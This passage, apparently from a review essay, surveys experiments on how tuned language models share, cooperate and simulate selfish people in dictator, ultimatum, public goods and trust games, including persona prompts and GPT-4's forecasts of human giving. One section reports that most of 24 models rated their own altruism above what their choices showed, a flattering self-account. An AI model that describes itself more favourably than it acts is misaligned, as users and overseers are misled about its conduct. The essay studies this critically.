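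A player must dislike inequality somewhat to prefer an even split. At r = ½, the best choice is to keep b²/(b² + (1 − b)²) of the money. A player with b = 0.5 gives half, while one with b = 0.6 keeps 0.36/0.52, or 69%, and gives 31%, which is close to the human average. A small difference in b is therefore enough to explain the gap between a typical chatbot and an average person, although no single value of b reproduces the variation among people.

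### Games in which the other player matters

In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the first player's offer, and then neither gets anything. Human proposers offer about 40% on average. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models matched that average.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, adapted the instructions of an experiment in Indian villages, where the stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The instructions encourage low offers by pointing out that the smallest possible offer earns the proposer the most if the responder cares only about money. The villagers offered 19% on average. Polachek and colleagues put the task to ten models, 150 times in each condition:

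| Proposer | Average offer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% |
| Human participants | 19% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% |

A high offer may come from generosity or from a calculation that the responder would reject a low one. Polachek and colleagues therefore had the same models play as dictators, who face no risk of rejection. GPT-5.1 and four others gave less in this role, as a strategic player would. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and three others gave more to a recipient who couldn't reject the offer than to one who could, which makes no sense as a strategy.

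Every prompt told the model to respond "as if you are human", so these choices are not purely the model's own. The hint about low offers may also have strongly affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% in Li and Shirado's dictator game, almost exactly the human average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which offered 2% here, often offered $90 to $99 out of $100 in an ultimatum game run by Xie and colleagues, who interpret those offers as altruism. However, the model may have been stating the share it meant to keep.

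In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the members. In a typical version with four players, each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group as a whole gains. People contribute about half of their money at first and less in later rounds.

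In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, eight of eleven models started out contributing about as much as people do, but none was close to the human level by the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change and one contributed less. In contrast, a simple simulated player that matches what others contribute went from giving 48% of its money to giving 7%, a decline much like the one seen in people. A first move that looks human is therefore weak evidence that a model is following a human strategy.

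In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, the experimenter multiplies it, and the banker decides how much to return. Xie and colleagues' chatbots mostly invested about half of their $100, whereas many people invested all of it. On this measure, the chatbots were more cautious than many people, even though they were more generous in the dictator game.

Affonso (2026) reports the widest range of results in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which compares 25 models in 38 games. The models played competitive games similarly and close to game theory's predictions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso attributes the differences to each company's training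 pipeline. But a company's models usually share pretraining data as well as post-training methods, so the pattern doesn't show that preference training caused the differences.

### Step-by-step reasoning lowers cooperation

Psychologists still dispute whether people cooperate intuitively and become more selfish when they deliberate. To test whether something similar happens in language models, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single round of a public goods game in a group of four. The game doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the four players, so a contributor got back half of what they put in.

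GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. The rate fell to 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of intermediate questions. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision reduced cooperation by 58%.

GPT-4o wrote the intermediate questions itself, and they were not always neutral. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model following that instruction is likely to keep its money, so part of the fall may come from the content of the steps rather than from reasoning itself.

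A second comparison avoids this problem by using models that companies had built to reason before answering. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model and found less cooperation with reasoning in all four families:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
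| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception because the same model can run with or without extended thinking, which barely affected its cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, although it gave away half its endowment in the dictator game.

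The word "greed" in the title fits the dictator game results poorly. Three of the four reasoning models gave between 28% and 32%, close to the human average, and o1 gave considerably more. Cooperation collapsed mainly in games where defection is the textbook strategy. Reasoning may have moved the models from the socially approved answer to the game-theoretic answer for a single round, though neither reliably predicts what people do.

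### What tuning adds to the base model

All the models described so far were tuned, so their generosity could come from pretraining. Isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing a tuned model with its base version. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made that comparison for six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four copies played ten rounds of a public goods game, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. Teo also varied the randomness of the output, the numerical precision and the framing of the instructions, for a total of 360 combinations.

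The regression coefficient implies that the tuned versions' opening contributions were higher than the base versions' by about a quarter of the endowment, or five tokens. Tuning had a larger effect on the opening contribution than any other setting, and model size had no detectable effect. Neither version behaved like people in later rounds. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the experiment Teo used for comparison, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

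This is the most direct evidence that tuning makes choices in these games more generous. But it comes from one model family, and because it treats post-training as a single step, it doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning. The base models' contributions also aren't strictly their own choices, since a base model has no fixed persona making them.

The best-known comparison of base and tuned models concerns moral judgement. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act. The abstract of an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes four studies. In the first, a range of models and 285 people from a representative US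 sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules. The models had to emulate people's decisions or advise on them, so their answers were not quite their own choices either.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't, such as when it meant staying in a hated job that helps many people. The models also endorsed inaction more often than people did in the other dilemmas.

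The second study (474 participants) confirmed the omission bias with reworded dilemmas, and the third (491 participants) confirmed it with everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Both also found a bias towards "no", which made many models reverse their advice when a question asked about the opposite action. On the Reddit dilemmas, the size of this bias was between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points in the four models, compared with 4.6 in people.

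To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on records of psychological experiments, did not. Centaur is an important control because it shows that fine-tuning does not always produce these biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from the effort to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

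The comparison supports Maier's explanation but can't show which stage of chat training was responsible. The reported differences are also in inaction and saying "no", not altruism, so they don't establish that chat training produced the extra altruism.

Later work complicates the yes–no result by showing that some of what looks like a moral preference in such a test is a reaction to the answer format. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials, and varied the question, the order of the answers and the answer words separately. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions. Several of the newest models seemed unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but the full test showed a strong bias towards one verdict. When the models explained their decisions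 in free text, the results agreed well with a separate graded measure of their moral stance.

Tuning can also introduce biases unrelated to morality. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one that is worth more on average. One question offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The bias score is the share of answers that favour the safer option when it is certain, minus the share that favour it when both options are risky. GPT-3 scored 0.00 as a base model, 0.24 with instruction tuning, and 0.67 with both instruction tuning and RLHF. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.29 after.

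Part of this increase may come from how Itzhak and colleagues measured it. They read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the available options but let the tuned models write theirs. A base model that can barely interpret the question would also score near zero, because it would answer both versions the same way.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, later found that tuning doesn't always shift scores in the same direction. In OLMo-7B, it lowered the certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13. They then swapped the instruction data of OLMo and T5 and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The starting point matters here, as it does in the formula for preference training, so the same tuning recipe might make one model much more generous and another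 only slightly so. However, these experiments used only instruction data and did not measure generosity.

### Self-descriptions and choices

If a tuned model had one stable level of altruism, its description of itself should match its choices. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested this on 24 models. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism. It also chose between a self-interested and an altruistic option in 17 dilemmas, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it. Andric had removed the middle options because every model in a pilot study always chose the balanced one.

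The 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average, but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of them had self-ratings more than five percentage points above their rate of altruistic choices. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89% but choosing altruistically 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B chose altruistically more often than their self-ratings suggested. Claude rated itself at 81% and chose altruistically 85% of the time, while Llama rated itself at 45% and did so 62% of the time.

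The two percentages measure different things, so the average gap between them doesn't necessarily show what Andric calls "virtue signaling". The first is an average position on a rating scale and the second is a proportion of choices, so even an honest person's scores could differ. The correlation across models, which avoids that problem, was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so self-ratings may predict choices moderately well or not at all. The choices were also framed as advice to a friend, which Andric acknowledges is different from a model choosing for itself.

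Even so, there is little reason to expect a model's description of its values to closely match how it divides money, because preference training doesn't require the two to agree. A judge can prefer a warm self-description in one conversation and a cautious recommendation in another. The model's "own" preference is therefore better understood as a set of tendencies that vary with the question, the format and the amount of reasoning.

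These tendencies are related. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), altering one pattern of internal activity, found with the dictator game, also changed how much a model invested in a trust game. To learn whether the assistant's generosity spreads to the roles it plays or to its forecasts of other people's choices, a researcher needs to measure all three with the same game, wording and reasoning setting. Otherwise, a difference between two prompts could be mistaken for a difference between the assistant and the people it simulates.

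### Whether a choice without money is a choice

A model that "gives" $5 loses nothing, so its answer may be only a statement about giving. Polachek and colleagues' results lend this some support. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, but only one of the ten models steadily lowered its offers, even though the highest stake was 10,000 times the lowest.

People also make similar choices with imaginary money, as Long and Krause's work with lottery tickets suggests. But people know what the money would be worth to them, and a researcher can check their hypothetical answers by paying them, whereas there is no obvious way to pay a language model.

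A stronger reply is that a choice can have consequences for others even if the chooser loses nothing. When a model acts as an agent with access to an account, its output determines who gets the money. Li and Shirado's repeated public goods games are a small-scale example. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players had earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players had earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95% of the time, but its cooperation fell as it played with o1, and the groups' overall cooperation rate ended below 50%. The points were imaginary, but each model's choices changed what the other players received and did next.

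On this view, "selfish" describes how a model distributes money, not what it wants. That definition is enough for studying the effects of training. But none of these experiments gave a model real money to allocate, so we can't be sure that a model that splits $10 evenly in a questionnaire would do the same with a customer's account.

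## Whether a persona prompt brings back realistic selfishness

A tuned model that shares money too generously as itself will often keep it when a one-sentence prompt asks it to play a selfish person. But real selfish people share some of the time, and models playing them often don't. The experiments that came closest to a realistic population also had to give the model some form of information about how selfish that population was.

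### Three one-sentence motives

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They want to use language models the way economists use *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, and call the simulated person *Homo silicus*. One of their experiments uses dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002.

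The dictator in these games chooses between two fixed allocations instead of dividing a sum freely. In one game, she can have 600 while the other player gets 300, or have 500 while the other player gets 700. Horton and colleagues wrote three personas of one sentence each, and each persona implies a choice:

- Self-interested ("You only care about your own payoff"): she takes the 600.
- Efficient ("You only care about the total payoff of both players"): she takes the 500, because the total is then 1,200 instead of 900.
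- Inequity-averse ("You only care about fairness between players"): she also takes the 500, because the gap between the players is then 200 instead of 300.

They ran six such games on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, 100 times per persona for each game. Without a persona, the models chose very differently from people, even though their training data almost certainly included the original experiment. Llama leaned towards selfish choices and the other three towards the larger total. With a persona, all four models followed the stated motive almost perfectly. The main exception was a game with a spiteful option, which none of Charness and Rabin's subjects chose. Models given the fairness persona should have chosen it, but Llama and DeepSeek did not, so their choices in this game were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o and Claude.

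Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of personas that best matched the human subjects. For each persona, they recorded the share of runs that chose the "Left" allocation in each of the six games, which gives a list of six numbers, v. They then chose the weights w that minimise

‖w_E · v_E + w_I · v_I + w_S · v_S − v_human‖²

where E, I and S stand for efficient, inequity-averse and self-interested. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% efficient and 10% inequity-averse. The other three models needed no inequity-averse agents, and their self-interested share was between 51% and 56%.

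Horton and colleagues tested the mixtures on two-stage games that they had not used for fitting. In these games, player A either takes a fixed allocation or lets player B choose between two others, and B has to choose without knowing what A did. For each model, they drew 100 agents according to the weights and had them play both roles. The mean squared error in the share choosing "Left" was 0.182 for models without a persona and 0.094 for the mixtures. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 43 and 31 percentage points, so the mixtures were clearly better but their error was still large.

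### Obedience, believability and the human mix

A player can obey "You only care about your own payoff" without knowing anything about people. In the game above, it only has to notice that 600 is more than 500. A few lines of code could play all three personas in the one-stage games, and since the models obeyed almost perfectly, fitting that code to the human data would give similar weights. In a two-stage game, a self-interested player A needs some idea of what B will do, so the model may contribute more there. But Horton and colleagues compared their mixtures only with models that had no persona, so how much it contributes is unknown.

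The 53% came from Charness and Rabin's subjects. If those subjects had been more generous, the same procedure would have produced a smaller weight, and GPT-4o would have played that mixture too.

The 53% figure is also not an estimate of how many people are selfish. Someone who shares when it costs little and keeps the money when it costs a lot fits none of the three personas, so the fitting procedure can represent her only as a mix of them. If every persona always followed its rule, GPT-4o's mixture could produce only eight shares for "Left" (0, 10, 37, 47, 53, 63, 90 or 100%). The human shares in two of the games were 27% and 78%, each at least ten points from any of these.

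None of this is an objection to what Horton and colleagues set out to do. They offer a way to calibrate simulated subjects, with motives from economic theory and proportions from data, and for that purpose an obedient model is ideal. But whether training has changed a model's simulations of other people is a separate question, and it requires distinguishing three achievements:

- Obedience: the model acts on a motive that the prompt states.
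- Believability: the model plays a selfish person the way selfish people behave, including the occasions when they share, trust or repay.
- The human mix: from descriptions that don't mention selfishness, the model produces about as many selfish people as there are in a real population.

If a model acts selfishly when a persona prompt tells it to, that rules out only the extreme view that the assistant's generosity comes through in every role. A model with a badly distorted picture of humanity could still pick the larger of two numbers on request. Testing whether the model reproduces the mix of selfish and generous choices that people make is more informative, because it can't copy that mix from the prompt.

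### Selfishness on request

Models were already following persona prompts in 2023. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from that year, which are now only of historical interest. Their role descriptions did not mention the payoffs, so the model had to work out what each character would do. One selfish role was "a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit", and another was a calculating politician. In the dictator game, the selfish characters gave 5% on average and the altruistic ones 44%. A control group, with no role or a neutral one such as "a helpful assistant", gave 18%. This is less than the human average of 28%, possibly because the instructions described the goal of the game as earning money for oneself.

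The same characters were less consistent in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish ones cooperated 41% of the time and the control group 56%. Some cooperation makes sense for a selfish player whose partner will return the favour, but two of the four scripted partners made the same move every round, one always cooperating and the other always defecting. Against the partner who always cooperated, defecting earned $7 a round and cooperating earned $5. Yet with the two older versions of GPT-3.5, the selfish characters cooperated more with this partner than with the one who always defected, as if returning a kindness.

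In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) varied the degree of selfishness using the "dark factor" of personality. Psychologists measure this trait by questionnaire, and it reflects how far someone puts their own interests first at other people's expense. The researchers described five levels of it to 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The lowest level described a person who prioritises fairness and cooperation, and the highest described one who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. Each model then played an ultimatum game, in which it could offer an even split of €40 or keep €32 and offer €8. The researchers compared the models with about 2,000 people who had made the same choice and completed the questionnaire.

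| Share offering the even split | Least selfish level | Most selfish level |
|---|---|---|
| 17 open models | 91% | 17% |
| People | 90% | 34% |

All 17 models became less fair as the described selfishness rose, which is strong evidence that they follow the persona prompt. But they exaggerated the selfishness. A third of the most selfish people still offered an even split, perhaps because they feared the other player would reject anything less, while the models offered one in only a sixth of their runs.

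GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the two commercial models that Ferraz and colleagues tested, were more extreme. They always offered the even split at the two lowest levels and never at the other three, including the middle level, which describes someone who balances their own interests against those of others.

The descriptions may account for some of the overshoot. In the description for the highest level, the person may even enjoy the suffering of others, which probably fits few of the people who scored highest on the questionnaire. A milder description might have produced a rate closer to the human one. The extreme wording would not easily explain the sudden switch in the GPT models, though, because the middle description is already mild.

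### Selfish people who repay trust

To judge whether a simulated selfish person is believable, researchers need to compare it with real selfish people. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) used data from an earlier experiment in which 82 women had played both a dictator game and a trust game. They classed women who gave away less than 5 of their 50 units in the dictator game as selfish, and those who gave 15 or more as unselfish. Each group made up about 30% of the women.

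Ou and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard to play a trust game as selfish people, as unselfish people and without a role. Both players start with 12 points. The sender can transfer 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenter triples the transfer.

In a single round, the selfish women returned 18% of what they could have sent back. The selfish version of Bard returned 17%, but selfish ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and selfish Claude returned nothing. As senders, selfish ChatGPT-4 and Claude players transferred 23% and 20% of their points, while selfish Bard and the selfish women sent about half.

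In Ou and colleagues' study, the unselfish women returned 20%, only two percentage points more than the selfish ones, so how much a woman gave in the dictator game barely predicted how much she would repay. The unselfish versions of the models returned between 37% and 50%. The models played selfish people as consistently selfish and unselfish people as consistently generous, which made the two groups differ more than they did among the real women.

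This is a form of caricature, and it occurs in both directions. In two of the three models, the selfish receivers returned too little, whereas they should have returned too much if preference training simply made every simulated person nicer. When a model is given only the word "selfish", it seems to act out the word's meaning rather than the behaviour of people who fit the description.

The study is a weak basis for conclusions about current models. Ou and colleagues queried the chatbots through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. They had each chatbot play 30 rounds against itself in one reply, so the rounds were not independent. The human sample was small and all female. Claude was also inconsistent as a selfish sender, sending 20% in the single round, 66% at the start of a six-round game, and 18% at the start of a six-round game that could end early.

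Ferraz and colleagues found a different failure of believability when the models played the responder in the ultimatum game and had to accept or reject an offer of €8 out of €40. Their account of how people behave is inconsistent. They write in their introduction that more selfish people accept unfair offers more readily, but in their results acceptance falls by 76 percentage points between the least and the most selfish group. The models matched neither pattern. Their acceptance rate rose from 69% at the lowest level of selfishness to 92% at the middle level, then fell to 75%.

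The models' explanations, however, changed as the prompt required. The share of justifications containing the word "fairness" dropped from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest, with a drop in both roles. So a responder could talk like a ruthless person and still make much the same choice as a considerate one. A researcher who read only the explanations would have concluded that the persona had worked.

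Ferraz and colleagues then tried to correct the responders' behavior with more explicit prompts. For the most selfish level, for example, they wrote that €8 is better than nothing. In the five models they retested, acceptance now rose with selfishness, as intended, but every model's acceptance rates moved further from the human rates.

### Villains and egoists

Economic games leave little room for acting. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested longer role-play with characters from novels. They selected 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, is at the top level, and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, is at the bottom. In the prompt, they addressed the model as an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked the model to continue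 the scene.

Other AI models graded the results. They listed every point at which the text departed from the character's profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5 · D − 0.1 · D_m + 0.15 · T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, D_m is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns of dialogue. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer scene has more room for mistakes.

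| Moral level | Average score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Scores drop most at the egoists, who put their own interests first but don't set out to hurt anyone. This makes the benchmark more relevant to selfishness than its title suggests. If the models resisted only cruelty, the largest drop should have come one level later. The drop appeared in nearly all the models, ranging from 0.24 in one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.65 in Qwen3-Max. Letting the models reason before answering slightly lowered the egoists' average score, from 2.74 to 2.69.

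Yi and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses the behaviour that selfish characters need, because it rewards honesty and consideration. As evidence, they report that negative traits received higher penalties than positive ones (3.41 compared with 3.16), and that "selfish" was among the most heavily penalised, at 3.52 for villains.

Their own figures for single traits fit a safety-training explanation less neatly. The penalty for "loyal" was 3.43 in moral paragons, about the same as for "selfish" in egoists (3.44), and 3.74 in villains, higher than any figure for "selfish". Safety training does not discourage loyalty, so at least some of the difficulty must have another source. A loyal villain may be a complicated character to play.

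Yi and colleagues also argue that villain role-play worsens most in the most safety-aligned models. They point to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains despite ranking near the top as general chatbots. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came last, and the two Claude models' scores dropped by 0.48 and 0.45 at the egoist level, close to the average drop. Since Yi and colleagues had no measure of how much safety training each model had received, the ranking can't show whether more of it makes models worse at playing villains.

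There is no comparison with base models, so it is unclear whether post-training caused the drop or the models were worse at portraying egoists from the start. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, so models may have had fewer of them to learn from. But egoists make up 27.5%, so scarcity would be a poor explanation for the main result.

The scoring raises other doubts. Each extra point of severity lowers the score by at least 0.5, so the drop of 0.43 is equivalent to less than one extra minor slip per character. The graders were AI models that had probably been through similar training and may have shared the blind spots of the models they graded. Yi and colleagues report no scores for human writers, who might also find a scheming egoist harder to write than a hero.

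A portrayal can also score low without making the character too kind. In one scene, two manipulative rulers are supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, and lost 16 points for it, whereas GLM-4.6 wrote a quieter contest of wits and lost 8. Claude's version was crude but not at all generous. Most selfishness in experiments is also much less dramatic. The third of dictator-game players who keep all ten dollars don't deceive or threaten anybody, so a model could portray Joffrey badly and still simulate them well.

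### A population of simulated people

Even if each simulated person is believable, a simulated population also needs the right proportion of each type. In the ultimatum game, Ferraz and colleagues ran equal numbers of agents at all five levels of selfishness, and 49% of the offers were fair, compared with 81% among people. At the lowest level, though, the models and the people made fair offers at almost the same rate. Much of the gap arises because most people are far from the ruthless end of the scale. The experiment did not test whether the models could predict this, because it fixed the number of agents at each level.

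*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) comes closest to directly testing the human mix. Ten tuned models each played 10,000 trials of the dictator game as people with randomly chosen ages, incomes, occupations and other demographic details. The bus drivers in the earlier example are personas of this kind. Each person also had one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, but no prompt mentioned selfishness or generosity. Ma discarded every trial in which the model got the resulting payoffs wrong, which removed 4% of GPT-4o's trials but 95% of the smallest Qwen model's.

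Most of the models' choices clustered at giving nothing and giving half. These are also the two most common human choices, but in Engel's figures, which Ma cites, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything, so about 42% gave some other amount. The models largely failed to produce these other amounts. Llama 3.1 70B had the most continuous spread, although it still differed from the human one. The comparison is not exact, because some of Ma's games let the dictator take money from the recipient, an option that lowers giving among people.

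Ma also checked whether each of 14 factors, some describing the person and some the situation, changed giving in the direction that human studies suggest. The human studies disagree on two of them. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on ten. GPT-4o matched it on two, both situational: whether the players would meet afterwards and whether the dictator could take money. None of the demographic details or personality types significantly affected what GPT-4o gave.

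Ma's suggested explanation is that developers train models not to rely on stereotypes, so sex and income may no longer affect their predictions of people's behaviour. If so, post-training would have made GPT-4o's simulations of other people more alike, but not more generous. This remains a conjecture without the base versions for comparison.

More detailed profiles can help. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, built 1,000 personas from a survey that used real money to measure 21 traits in 1,000 Americans. The personas played the ultimatum game, and the researchers compared the results with human data using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. With all 21 traits, the distance for GPT-4o fell by 69% in the responder's role and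 by 18% in the proposer's. The three models tested accepted almost any offer above 20 coins out of 100 without personas, but rejected low offers more often with them, as people do.

But the traits included altruism, trust, dislike of inequality and willingness to punish. Each prompt therefore stated how generous and how vengeful its person was, and the survey determined how many people of each kind there were. The result is a more detailed version of what Horton and colleagues achieved, and it shows that the model can follow 21 instructions at once. The smaller gains for proposers fit this reading, because a responder can apply a stated dislike of unfairness directly to the offer, while a proposer has to guess what someone else will accept, which the profile doesn't include.

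Recent models have the same difficulty turning a description into behaviour. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) compared 473 people with simulated populations from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They studied cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer, rather than selfishness. A typical question is how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

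The personas' answers to personality questionnaires largely matched their profiles. This was the easiest test, since the prompt had already stated the traits that the questionnaires measure. On the reflection tests, every persona that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played got full marks, however unreflective its profile. The other three models made some of the typical human mistakes, but between 49% and 85% of their personas had perfect scores, compared with fewer than 10% of people.

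Weatherhead and colleagues also asked for written decisions in two everyday situations, one about a restaurant booking and the other a medicine. They recorded whether each answer contained any of 15 behaviours, such as checking official guidance. In every simulated population, 8 to 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common than among people. The personas appealed to fairness or loyalty far more often than people did, and were more likely to keep a booking they felt obliged to honour.

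This looks like the assistant's own conscientiousness carrying over into the role, and it is the closest these persona experiments come to showing a prosocial skew across a whole population. Weatherhead and colleagues are more cautious. Some of the behaviours, such as consulting a regulator, became more common as the assigned level of reflection rose, which a fixed habit of the assistant would not explain. Longer answers could also produce the pattern, because the coding recorded only whether a behaviour appeared, and a longer answer tends to include more behaviours.

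Weatherhead and colleagues tested only prompts, not methods such as steering a model's internal activity. They also didn't test base models, so they can't tell how much of the uniformity comes from post-training. In studies that compared tuned and base models as predictors of human choices, neither selfish personas nor detailed profiles of the participants closed the gap between them.

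## What tuned models expect other people to do

GPT-4 and GPT-4o predict that people in dictator games will give away considerably more money than they really do. Preference training may have made these models too optimistic about people, but several other causes could produce the same error, and nobody seems to have published the same forecasts from a base model for comparison.

### Forecasts for 1,000 people

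Capraro and colleagues collected the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 38 articles, covering 12 countries. To reduce publication bias, they also asked other researchers for unpublished studies. Of the experiments, 94 used the standard game. In eight others, the dictator could also take money from the recipient, and in the remaining six, the dictator could only give everything or nothing.

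They then asked GPT-4 to estimate, with a margin of error, how many of 1,000 people in the experiment's country would make each choice. For an American experiment with ten $1 bills, it estimated that 200 would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave all of it.

To compare such answers with real data, the researchers needed the share of people at every 10% step from giving nothing to giving everything. When one of GPT-4's categories covered several steps, they divided its people evenly among them. For example, they counted the 300 people forecast to leave less than half as 75 people at each of $1, $2, $3 and $4. The converted forecast implies average giving of 37.5%.

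The table compares the forecasts with what people did. The averages cover all 94 standard games, and the other rows cover the 41 games with a full distribution of gifts.

| | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Gave some other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but the average gift it predicted was too high in 74 of the 94 games. This is mostly because it greatly overestimated how many people give all their money away, which raises the predicted average by 13 percentage points. It also predicted too few even splits, which lowers the average by 5 points.

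Predicting too many full givers is also not what we would expect if GPT models projected their own choices onto other people. In Li and Shirado's dictator games, GPT-4o almost always split the money equally, so projection would lead it to predict too many even splits.

Individual replies vary a lot around these averages. Capraro and colleagues print two of GPT-4's replies in full, and in both it estimates that only 5% of people would give everything. The average is 21.6%, so the estimates in some other replies must have been much higher. In some of those, GPT-4 may have confused keeping everything with giving everything, which would raise the average without any optimism about people.

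Individual forecasts could also be badly wrong. In one condition of a Spanish experiment, people gave 12% and GPT-4 predicted 52.5%. In another, labelled "Helping others", people gave 31% and GPT-4 predicted 30%. GPT-4 therefore predicted less giving in the condition where people gave more. The researchers seem to have used one reply per standard game, so part of this mismatch is probably chance.

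The overestimate remained when Capraro and colleagues used only papers from before 2021, around when GPT-4's training data ended, and when they used only experiments from English-speaking countries. The size of the error did not vary significantly with the length of the instructions, the number of citations or whether the participants were students. The check on students matters because the prompt was about people living in a country, whereas participants in many economic experiments are students.

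### Taking, boosting and stealing

GPT-4 correctly predicted that when dictators could also take money, fewer would give anything and fewer would split equally. Its predicted share of people giving a positive amount fell from 77.4% in the standard games to 55.5%, and its predicted share giving half fell from 23.6% to 8.5%. But it predicted average giving of 17.6%, whereas the real average was −16.7%, meaning that real dictators took more than they gave overall.

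The 23.6% is hard to reconcile with the 15.7% in the previous table. It may cover all 94 standard games instead of the 41 with full distributions. If so, GPT-4 came fairly close on even splits overall. It is therefore less certain that GPT-4 underestimates even splits than that it overestimates how many people give everything.

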